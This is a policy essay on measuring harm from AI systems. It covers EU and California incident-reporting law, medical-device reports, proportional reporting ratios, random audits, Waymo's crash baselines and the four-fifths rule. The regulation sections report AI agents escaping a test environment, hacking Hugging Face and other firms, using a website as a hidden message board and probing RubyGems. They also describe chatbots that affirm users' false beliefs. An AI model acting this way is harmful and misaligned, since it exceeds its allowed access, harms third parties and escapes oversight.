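Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the reporting duty as already in force for some systems in regulated products, though another reading is that nobody has to report until the classification rules apply. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish its guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

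The Act will also generally not apply to high-risk systems put on the market before the relevant date, unless the company later makes significant changes to their design. A bank could therefore use a credit-scoring system released in early 2027 for years, and its provider might never have to report an incident. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers must comply by August 2030.

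The duty for general-purpose models is clearer. Article 55 requires providers of models that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission issued a reporting template in November 2025 and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies that follow a voluntary code of practice should also identify the model, describe the chain of events, analyse the cause and include any related data on near misses. These details cover several fields of the advice-line record.

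Three known cases show how OpenAI has applied this duty. In July 2026, its models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published that September, OpenAI did not file reports on two other events. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, according to outside researchers, agents targeted RubyGems, a public software library, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the library for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the alleged attempt.

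Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, and notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an event must be to qualify. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that similar incidents in the future may not have to be reported. By October the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, after agents from both companies hacked other firms. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these events.

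The RubyGems case also shows a general weakness of self-reporting. The AI Office learned of the event, but outside researchers had to reveal it. If companies decide which incidents are serious enough to report, the number of reports will depend partly on how cautious their lawyers are.

### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. According to the law firm O'Melveny, members of the public can also report incidents, and large developers risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

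The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), if someone dies or is injured as a result;
- loss of control of a model, again if it causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a very high bar;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

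The Hugging Face break-in tested this definition within months. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow, an official in the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators instead. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blamed the governor's earlier veto of a broader bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

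A report of a qualifying incident would still contain little information. The text on the legal database Counsel Stack requires four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not require a severity grade or a measure of exposure. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries contain predictions, which can't replace records of harm.

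The state has not yet published figures under the law. Its first annual summary of critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because the law defines these incidents so narrowly, the summary may contain few or none, and an empty report would not be evidence that frontier models did no harm in 2026.

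*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and argues that California should make sure developers report enough about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. If they keep California's definition, they will also miss most of the harm that concerns ordinary users, such as bad medical advice or a wrongly rejected job application.

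### Reports about medical devices

Harm from medical devices has been recorded for longer. American manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or when it malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one. Hospitals also have reporting duties, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a searchable database. In principle, this system is close to what an AI regulator would want.

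Incident reports often lack the information needed to tell whether AI contributed to a problem. For *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them (25%) and that another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. The rest concerned other faults. Counting all 429 as AI incidents would therefore greatly overstate the total, while counting only the 108 would miss any of the unclear cases in which AI played a part.

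Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, looked at reports for roughly 950 devices and found that a handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports. The other products probably made mistakes too, but some devices are used far more than others, and some errors are much easier to notice. A patient can see that a glucose meter is giving absurd readings, while a radiologist whose software misses a small tumour may not find out for years, and may then blame the disease or her own reading of the scan. The FDA's categories were also designed for mechanical faults, and do not suit a model whose accuracy declines because a hospital's patients differ from those in the model's training data.

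Harmful reactions to medicines are also under-reported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared reports with more complete counts. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, though severe reactions were reported somewhat more often. Reporting systems for AI are much newer, and AI users are rarely trained to recognise harmful effects, so there is little reason to expect more complete reporting.

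### What companies can see in their own data

AI companies hold data on how many people use their systems and what happens in the conversations, which is the information outsiders lack most. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues), a study Anthropic published in January 2026, examined about 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment", meaning that the chatbot might lead users to believe false things, adopt value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their own values.

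An automated system graded each conversation, so that researchers did not have to read them all. A severe case might involve a chatbot confirming a user's belief that neighbours were spying on him, or writing a message to a partner that the user then sent word for word. The rates of severe cases were:

| What the conversation might distort | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| The user's picture of reality | About 1 in 1,300 |
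| The user's value judgments | About 1 in 2,100 |
| The user's actions | About 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at roughly one conversation in 50 to 70. A severe-case rate of one in 1,300 would still mean about 77,000 conversations out of 100 million.

These figures have a numerator, a denominator and a severity grade, which makes them more useful than any collection of news stories. But they measure only the potential for harm, because the researchers could see what the chatbot had written and sometimes how the user replied, but not whether the user later lost a job or a marriage. In a few conversations, users said they had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it. The study covers one company's consumer product, and that company chose the definitions.

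Users in the study tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others. People often like to be agreed with, and someone who has just been told that his suspicions are correct is unlikely to complain. A regulator that relied on complaints would therefore miss many of these cases, and a company that trained its models to win good ratings might make them more common. The researchers also found that potentially disempowering conversations became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, but could not establish why.

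### How reports can double while the harm rate falls

Companies' usage figures would also help outsiders interpret the number of reports. Suppose a chatbot's users hold 10 million conversations in one year and send 200 reports of harm, then hold 40 million conversations the next year and send 400 reports. Outsiders who saw only the report counts would know that reports had doubled, but not that the rate had halved from 20 to 10 per million conversations.

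It would be a mistake to stop there, because the number of reports is not the number of harms. Suppose that one harmed user in ten sent a report in the first year, and that the company then moved the complaint form to a page that few people could find. In the second year only one in twenty-five reported:

| Invented figures | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 40 million |
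| Reports | 200 | 400 |
| Reports per million conversations | 20 | 10 |
| Share of harmed users who report | 10% | 4% |
| Actual harms | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Actual harms per million conversations | 200 | 250 |

The actual rate of harm has risen by a quarter, while the reported rate has halved. A news story about a death could instead raise the reported rate, by prompting people to report things they had previously ignored. In either case, someone has to estimate the share of harms that go unreported, for instance by surveying a random sample of users.

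The denominator can also mislead. A company that encourages users to start a new conversation for each question will have more conversations and a lower rate of harm per conversation, although nobody is any safer. Counting users would avoid this, but it would treat someone who asks for one recipe like someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day. The choice is easier for driverless cars, because crash reports can be divided by miles driven. Chatbots have no equally natural unit, and the activity of an AI agent that works unattended for a week is even harder to count.

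### Searching for signals when exposure is unknown

Drug-safety agencies have long relied on reports of suspected reactions, often without good data on how many people took each drug. One of their methods is to compare the kinds of reactions reported for each drug. If rashes make up a much larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all others, the agency has a reason to investigate.

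The usual measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). An agency sorts its reports into four groups:

| | Reports of the harm in question | Reports of any other harm |
|---|---|---|
| The product in question | *a* | *b* |
| All other products | *c* | *d* |

It then calculates:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

Using British drug-safety data, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) suggested treating a result as a signal if there are at least three cases, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is at least 2, and a chi-squared test gives a value of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

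Suppose a regulator has 5,400 reports about chatbots. Of the 400 reports about a chatbot called Alder, 40 concern wrong doses of medicine. Of the 5,000 about other chatbots, 100 do. Wrong doses make up 10% of Alder's reports and 2% of the others', so the PRR is 5. The chi-squared value is about 91, far above 4. The regulator should investigate Alder's answers about medicines.

The PRR compares shares of reports rather than rates of harm, so it does not show that Alder is five times as dangerous. If Alder's developer fixed most of its other faults, the 360 other reports might fall to 90 while the 40 dosing reports stayed the same. Wrong doses would then make up 31% of Alder's reports, and the PRR would rise to about 15, although the chatbot had become safer overall. A chatbot that caused five times as much of every kind of harm as other chatbots would have a PRR of about 1 for each kind, so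 the method would not detect the difference.

The SIrUS Project could accept a similar weakness because Coupland had chosen not to consider the number of victims. For a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people, the number of people harmed is a large part of what a regulator needs to know.

The method also needs thousands of reports about many products, all sorted into the same categories, and nobody has such a collection for AI. A PRR calculated from the AI Incident Database would mostly reflect which companies journalists associate with which scandals. But the method could work if regulators built a shared reporting system, and it would not require companies to disclose how many users they have.

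### Harms that nobody reports

Some harm goes unreported because nobody recognizes it as an incident. Suppose software wrongly refuses a woman's application for housing benefit. She believes the letter saying that she does not qualify. She may not know that software was involved, and even if she suspects an error, she cannot tell that it also happened to thousands of others. If her landlord evicts her months later, nobody will connect the eviction with the software.

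Something similar happened in Michigan, where, starting in 2013, an automated system called MiDAS accused people of unemployment fraud and demanded repayments with heavy penalties. It was rule-based software, much simpler than current AI. The state later reviewed 22,427 cases that the system had decided without human involvement and found no fraud in about 93% of them. Many of these people knew they were innocent, but it took a systematic review to show how often the system was wrong.

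A regulator could find such errors by checking a random sample of decisions instead of waiting for complaints. In a hypothetical example, an agency's software refuses 100,000 applications a year, and 20 people appeal successfully. Auditors re-examine 1,000 randomly chosen refusals and find that 60 were wrong. The estimated error rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 7.5%, so the software probably made between 4,500 and 7,500 wrongful refusals, compared with the 20 found through appeals. An audit like this also solves the exposure problem, because the agency knows how many decisions the software made.

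This works only where a decision has a right answer that someone can check. Hoffmann mentions other harms that rarely appear as separate incidents, including AI's energy use, students' overreliance on AI, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. An auditor cannot tell from one conversation whether it made a teenager lonelier. Researchers would need to follow groups of people over time, or randomly assign some of them to use a system less. The same applies to much of chatbot users' distress, since many of them were unhappy before they started using chatbots.

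### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies and civil-liberties groups can both object to giving outsiders more data. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes, often believing that nobody else will read what they write. A government office with access to millions of these conversations could itself cause harm, especially in a country that persecutes its critics.

This is a good argument against handing over transcripts, but most fields in a harm record do not require them. A regulator can learn that 900 of 31,000 calls concerned chest pain without hearing any of the calls. Anthropic's study shows that a company can classify conversations automatically and publish only the totals. If investigators need details of a particular injury, they can ask the injured person for permission.

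Protecting privacy still limits what the data can show, which is why Coupland could not give separate figures for soldiers. An AI company that records nothing about its users' age or health cannot tell whether its chatbot is more dangerous for children or people with depression than for other users. Surveys of volunteers could supply some of this information, but people who take part may differ from those who refuse.

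The trade-secret objection is that usage figures reveal a company's market position, while incident reports may reveal how its models work or where their security is weak. Attackers could use an account of an unrepaired flaw. Both laws allow for these concerns. California may not put trade secrets in its public summary, and only staff who need the reports on internal use of frontier models may see them. In the EU, a company under investigation can see the AI Office's file, but the Office must protect other parties' business secrets. It may still disclose what it needs to prove an infringement, and it must publish its decisions.

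Confidential reporting answers most of the commercial objection, but outsiders still can't check whether the regulator has judged well, as with secret weapons reviews. A reasonable compromise would be to publish rates and keep the counts confidential. If a company disclosed that its chatbot had caused 12 reported injuries per 10 million conversations, competitors would learn little about its sales as long as it did not also publish the number of injuries. Calculating a confidence interval requires the counts, so the regulator, or an independent auditor with access to them, would have to publish the interval alongside the rate.

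## Baselines: driverless cars compared with human drivers

Outsiders can measure the harm from driverless taxis better than the harm from any other AI system. A crash is a distinct event that usually leaves damage, and the operator knows how far its cars have driven. American regulators require operators to report crashes, and police records show how often human drivers crash in the same cities.

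Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. It carries paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel.

### What operators must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, has required crash reports since 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules. The operator of a driverless car has five days to report a crash on a public road if:

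- someone dies or goes to hospital;
- a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist;
- an airbag deploys;
- a vehicle needs towing.

Operators report less serious crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that, they must report only if their car hit something or was the only vehicle involved, so they can leave out a small dent left by another driver who ran into their stationary taxi. The order applies if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't avoid reporting a crash by handing control to a human at the last moment. Alleged crashes count even if the company has not verified them. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation.

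NHTSA uses these reports to find defects. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) calls the order an early-warning mechanism and says it is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency declined to require mileage figures or reports of near misses, partly because of the burden on companies. The federal records therefore give the number of crashes but not the miles driven. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Its competitors do not, so outsiders can't tell how often their cars crash per mile, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group.

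### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety website, Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
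| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The figures cover injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and they include crashes that were someone else's fault.

The injury rate corresponds to about 182 Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. With that many crashes, chance makes little difference, and the larger doubts are about the human figures. If we treat the human rate as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 79% to 85%. The last row depends on only about three Waymo crashes, against 58 expected, but even there the lower end of the interval is about 85%.

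### Matching the streets

Suppose human drivers in a city have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. They drive a fifth of their miles downtown, so their overall rate is 2.8. A driverless taxi fleet drives four-fifths of its miles downtown and has a rate of 4. The taxis are safer than human drivers, who would have a rate of 5.2 on the same mix of streets, even though the taxis' rate is higher than the human drivers' overall rate.

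Waymo adjusts for this by dividing each area into small cells and giving more weight to the human crash rate in cells where its taxis drive more. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because the crashes in police records involve an average of 1.8 vehicles. When two human drivers collide, both have crashed, so counting each collision once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

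The comparison is still imperfect. Human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, even though crash rates are generally higher late at night.

### Crashes the police never hear about

Waymo has to report injuries that a human driver might settle privately. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of human injury crashes. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate, counting every 68 police-reported crashes as 100. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%.

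The correction is a national estimate, and the true share may differ between cities. The airbag comparison is a useful check because it doesn't use this correction, and it shows the same 82% reduction.

### What outside researchers found

IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, instead left the human figures unchanged and removed the driverless crashes that an ordinary person would not have reported. They read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

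That left 64 crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower for all such crashes and 81% lower for those with injuries. The method involves judgment, but an independent group that didn't use Waymo's correction for unreported crashes reached almost the same injury result.

Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there, too few for a reliable comparison.

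The San Francisco result shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS puts it at 1.27. Removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes lowers its figure to about 4.6, more than three times the IIHS figure. In Phoenix, the same step lowers Waymo's figure to 1.33, the same as the IIHS figure.

Much of the gap in San Francisco probably arises because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while the taxis drove mainly in the denser city of San Francisco during its study. Replacing Waymo's human rate with the IIHS rate, after adding the correction for unreported crashes, would cut Waymo's advantage in San Francisco from 90% to about 64%. Waymo's baseline is probably fairer because it follows the taxis' routes more closely, but a reader who saw only one of these percentages would not know how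 much it depended on the area chosen for the human baseline.

Empty cars also affect the comparison, because they have nobody inside to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS study, 31 were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the size of this effect using crashes of driverless cars from several companies. People were injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the crashes with human drivers. Among driverless cars with someone inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. This gap is in how often a crash causes injury, so the 42% can't be applied to Waymo's 82% advantage. The airbag figures suggest that most of that advantage is real, since an airbag can deploy in an empty car.

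Whether to adjust for empty cars depends on the question. A passenger wants to know the risk in an occupied taxi. For a city counting injuries, an empty car that hurts fewer people is a real benefit, though empty trips also add traffic.

Jang's study compared the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. This did not require mileage data, so the study could include operators that keep their mileage secret. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, and single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share. As with the proportional reporting ratio for medicines, these shares cannot show which group crashes more often overall.

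Jang also found gaps in the reports. In 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the operator recorded the deployment in one part of the form but left it out of the written account. Researchers who rely on these accounts can therefore underestimate how serious some crashes were.

### Insurance claims

Insurance records allow a comparison that does not depend on police reports. Waymo (2024) describes a study with the insurer Swiss Re that drew its human baseline from more than 500,000 liability claims and 200 billion miles of driving. A liability claim is a rough sign of fault, because the injured party is asking the other driver's insurer to pay.

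Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injury. The expected numbers for human drivers were 78 and 26, according to figures quoted by Human Progress, a website about improvements in living standards. Both injury claims were still open. The 92% reduction in injury claims rests on those two cases, so the confidence interval is wide, from about 72% to 99%. Waymo also took part in the study, which makes the IIHS results more valuable as an independent check.

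Safety records differ between driverless car companies, so a good record for Waymo does not show that driverless cars in general are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used Uber drivers in San Francisco as its main baseline. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, while Cruise's crashed more often. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. NHTSA later found that Cruise had not fully reported the crash, so the accuracy of even compulsory crash reports depends partly on a company's honesty.

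### How many miles would prove that fewer people die?

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel before researchers could show that they kill fewer people than human drivers. They used a death rate for human drivers of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

If deaths happen at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *m* miles is:

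P(no deaths) = e^(−*rm*)

This chance falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3. A fleet with no deaths must therefore drive about 3/*r* miles before we can say with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human one:

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo has driven almost exactly that far, 271.3 million miles. At the human rate, we would expect about three deaths over this distance. But the calculation applies only to a fleet with no deaths. With a single death, the 95% interval for expected deaths would be about 0.03 to 5.6. That range includes three, so the fleet could still be no safer than human drivers.

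Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its category of serious injury or death gives indirect evidence about deaths, since only about three crashes fell into it, but Waymo marks cases as unknown when it cannot obtain the police report.

Fatality rates also depend on what is counted. RAND counts people killed, while Waymo counts vehicles in fatal crashes, and one crash can involve several vehicles. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect human drivers to be in six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. Teoh and colleagues found none in the first 50 million miles, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same result.

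To measure driverless cars' death rate to within about 20% either way, researchers would need to observe roughly 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, more than thirty times Waymo's total so far. If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, it will take even more miles, because deaths will be rarer.

The large total also hides differences between software releases, because Waymo combines the miles from all of them. Suppose a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. One injury crash in the first million miles would be unremarkable at either rate, but about 27 in 20 million miles, instead of the expected 13, would be hard to explain as chance. Waymo's taxis drive millions of miles a week, so the company could notice such a change within months, while a smaller operator might need years.

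### Which human driver?

Waymo's baseline is the average of all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog (2026), a publication critical of car dependence, called this bar far too low in its headline on the IIHS study. The IIHS researchers write that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a driverless car "safe". They distinguish how people drive from how well a person could drive, and consider both worth measuring.

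British law uses a more demanding comparison. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles intended to make driverless vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall.

The crash rate of careful drivers is hard to estimate. Police can record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody knows how many miles people drive drunk without crashing. If careful drivers drove 90% of the miles and had 60% of the injury crashes, their rate would be about 2.5, compared with the average human rate of 3.77 that Waymo uses. Waymo's own rate would still be 73% lower than theirs. To match Waymo while driving 90% of the miles, careful drivers could have only about 16% of the crashes. These shares are invented, but based on this example, a stricter baseline would probably reduce Waymo's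 advantage without removing it.

Waymo makes a similar comparison in simulation before it releases software. It models an unimpaired driver who is always watching the danger ahead, and checks whether its system avoids collisions as well as that driver would. This method can test specific situations, but the result depends on the model's assumptions.

Another possible baseline is a human-driven car with modern safety aids, such as automatic braking, which can prevent some collisions even if the driver is careless. In the Swiss Re study, cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years had fewer claims than the average car, but Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those newer cars. As more people buy cars with these aids, the average will improve, so a regulator that permanently used today's average as its standard would eventually allow driverless cars that were worse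 than the average human-driven car.

The best baseline depends on the decision. A city that wants to know whether driverless taxis will reduce injuries should compare them with the trips they replace. At Waymo's crash rates, injury crashes would increase only if its cars drove more than five and a half miles for every human-driven mile they replaced. But replacing a bus journey with a taxi ride may increase injury crashes, since buses are generally safer per passenger. A careful and competent driver is a better baseline for judging whether a particular manoeuvre was acceptable. Using the average driver as a permanent limit would raise the same circularity objection that critics made to the SIrUS Project, because an average only reflects what people already tolerate.

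### The November 2026 freeway ban

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo taxis entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another Waymo taxi tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

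Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time that year the company had halted freeway rides in California.

The ban may look like an overreaction, given the company's 82% lower injury rate. In July, Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of state highway safety offices, had argued for judging these cars on millions of miles of data. He warned against "overreactions caused by a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reported.

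The 82% figure does not cover freeways. Waymo excluded them because it had too few freeway miles, and IIHS excluded them too. The DMV therefore had no published average for the roads it was regulating. It did cite "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. A low average crash rate on other roads does little to protect workers in a closed freeway lane, who depend on drivers staying out of it.

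These incidents also show that near misses are useful evidence. A car that enters a work zone without hitting anything has not crashed under NHTSA's definition, so the federal order does not require its operator to report the event. Waiting for injuries would have produced clearer data, but workers would have been hurt.

The ban may also cause injuries, because some passengers will switch to human-driven cars and others will take longer routes through city junctions. Without reliable freeway crash rates for Waymo, nobody can say whether the ban will prevent more injuries than it causes. That uncertainty is a stronger reason to lift the ban after Waymo shows that it has fixed the fault than to lift it while the cars may still drive into construction zones. Waymo could show this by testing its cars in staged zones, for example.

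American law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, even if the vehicles are safer than average in other respects. In December 2025, Waymo announced a software recall after its taxis had illegally passed stopped school buses, although the company knew of no injuries. Taxis rarely encounter children getting off buses, so a serious fault in those encounters could leave the overall injury rate almost unchanged.

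### What other uses of AI lack

Most other AI systems have no comparable record of human performance. If a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice, the fair comparison might be a doctor, a web search, a relative or no advice at all. Each has a different error rate, and the chatbot's developer may not know which one the user would otherwise have chosen. Choosing a baseline for a companion chatbot is even harder, because it may replace loneliness for one user and an evening with friends for another.

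Even where AI takes over a defined job, employers have rarely measured how well people did it. A benefits office may know how many applications its staff refused but not how many of those refusals were wrong. Once software has replaced the staff, it may be too late to find out how often they were wrong, although old case files would allow a partial check.

The health insurer with the advice line could avoid this problem by measuring its nurses' results first. It could record what they told callers with chest pain and follow up a month later to learn which callers had been seriously ill. When it introduced the AI system, it could assign callers at random to the nurses or the AI, with a nurse checking the AI's advice before the caller received it. Random assignment would make the two groups alike on average, which Waymo can only approximate by matching streets. But the nurse would correct some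 of the AI's mistakes, so the trial would measure the system with supervision. To learn how the AI performed alone, the insurer would have to compare the AI's uncorrected advice with the callers' later diagnoses.

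## Thresholds: how much harm is too much

Suppose the health insurer's study finds serious harm after 10 of every 10,000 chest-pain calls that nurses handle, and after 15 of every 10,000 that the AI handles. To decide whether to switch the AI off, the insurer also needs a threshold, and probably several, because some responses are far more disruptive than others. Filing a report might take someone an hour, while closing the advice line would leave thousands of callers without help.

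A reasonable scale would demand stronger evidence for more drastic action:

| Action | Suitable trigger | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Report | One event that fits a written definition | A reasonable suspicion |
| Investigate | An unusual number or pattern of events | A rough statistic, even if chance might explain it |
| Restrict | A likely excess of harm, or a known fault, in a particular use | Enough to make a real problem probable; less if the restriction is short and the harm could be severe |
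| Ban or withdraw | Harm that outweighs the benefit, even after narrower remedies | Strong evidence about both the harm and the benefit |

American regulators of driverless cars already follow parts of this scale. NHTSA makes operators report alleged crashes before anyone has verified them, and California barred Waymo from freeways without waiting for an injury. By contrast, the SIrUS mortality limits of 25% in the field and 5% in hospital led directly to the most serious consequence, a finding that the weapon was unlawful. Governments might have accepted the same limits more readily if exceeding them had only triggered a closer review.

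### Fixed numbers, baselines and weighing

The insurer could set its threshold as a fixed number, such as 12 serious harms per 10,000 chest-pain calls. Staff could check it in minutes, and the AI's developer would know in advance what to aim for. But if a nearby hospital closed and sicker people began to call, the harm rate could exceed the threshold even if the advice had not become worse.

A comparison with a baseline, such as "no worse than the nurses", accounts for callers becoming sicker as long as the nurses' callers have become sicker too. The insurer would have to keep some nurses answering calls and keep measuring their results. It would also have to defend its choice of baseline, since that choice greatly changed Waymo's apparent advantage in San Francisco.

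The insurer could also weigh the harm against the benefit and the available alternatives. It could then take account of callers who would otherwise have had no advice, or of a cheap change that would prevent most of the harm. This method fits the circumstances best but is the least predictable. Two honest people with the same figures may reach different answers, and a company can't be sure of the answer before launching a product.

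A regulator can combine the three methods, for example by using a fixed number to decide when to investigate and weighing to decide the outcome. American employment law has worked roughly like this for almost fifty years.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces American employment discrimination law, and three other federal agencies adopted guidelines on hiring tests that include the four-fifths rule. If the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of "adverse impact", another name for disparate impact.

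Suppose an employer selects 48 of 80 men and 12 of 40 women. The calculation has three steps:

1. The selection rates are 48/80 = 60% for men and 12/40 = 30% for women.
2. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 30/60 = 0.5.
3. Since 0.5 is below 0.8, the figures indicate adverse impact.

To pass, the employer would have had to select at least 20 of the women. A statistical test agrees with the rule here. It divides the gap between the two rates by the gap that chance would typically produce, using the overall selection rate of 60 in 120, or 0.5:

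z = (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ √[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/80 + 1/40)] ≈ 3.1

Statisticians usually call a result significant if *z* is above 1.96. Chance alone would produce a value at least that far from zero, in either direction, about once in 20 times, and one at least 3.1 from zero about once in 500.

The rule and the test can also disagree. EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), a guide for employers, gives an example with a small sample of white and Black applicants. Restated for men and women, the example has an employer selecting 16 of 80 men (20%) and 3 of 20 women (15%). The ratio is 0.75, so the employer fails the rule. But *z* is only about 0.5, and if the employer had chosen one more woman and one fewer man, women would have had the higher rate. The agencies would not assume adverse impact from these figures alone, but they might if the same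 gap continued for years.

An employer can also pass the rule despite a real difference. In the guide's example, rejecting everyone with an arrest record would exclude 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants. The selection rates would be 90% and 96%, a ratio of about 0.94, although Hispanic applicants would be two and a half times as likely to be rejected. This difference would become statistically significant at about 140 applicants in each group. The agencies said they would treat this difference as adverse impact.

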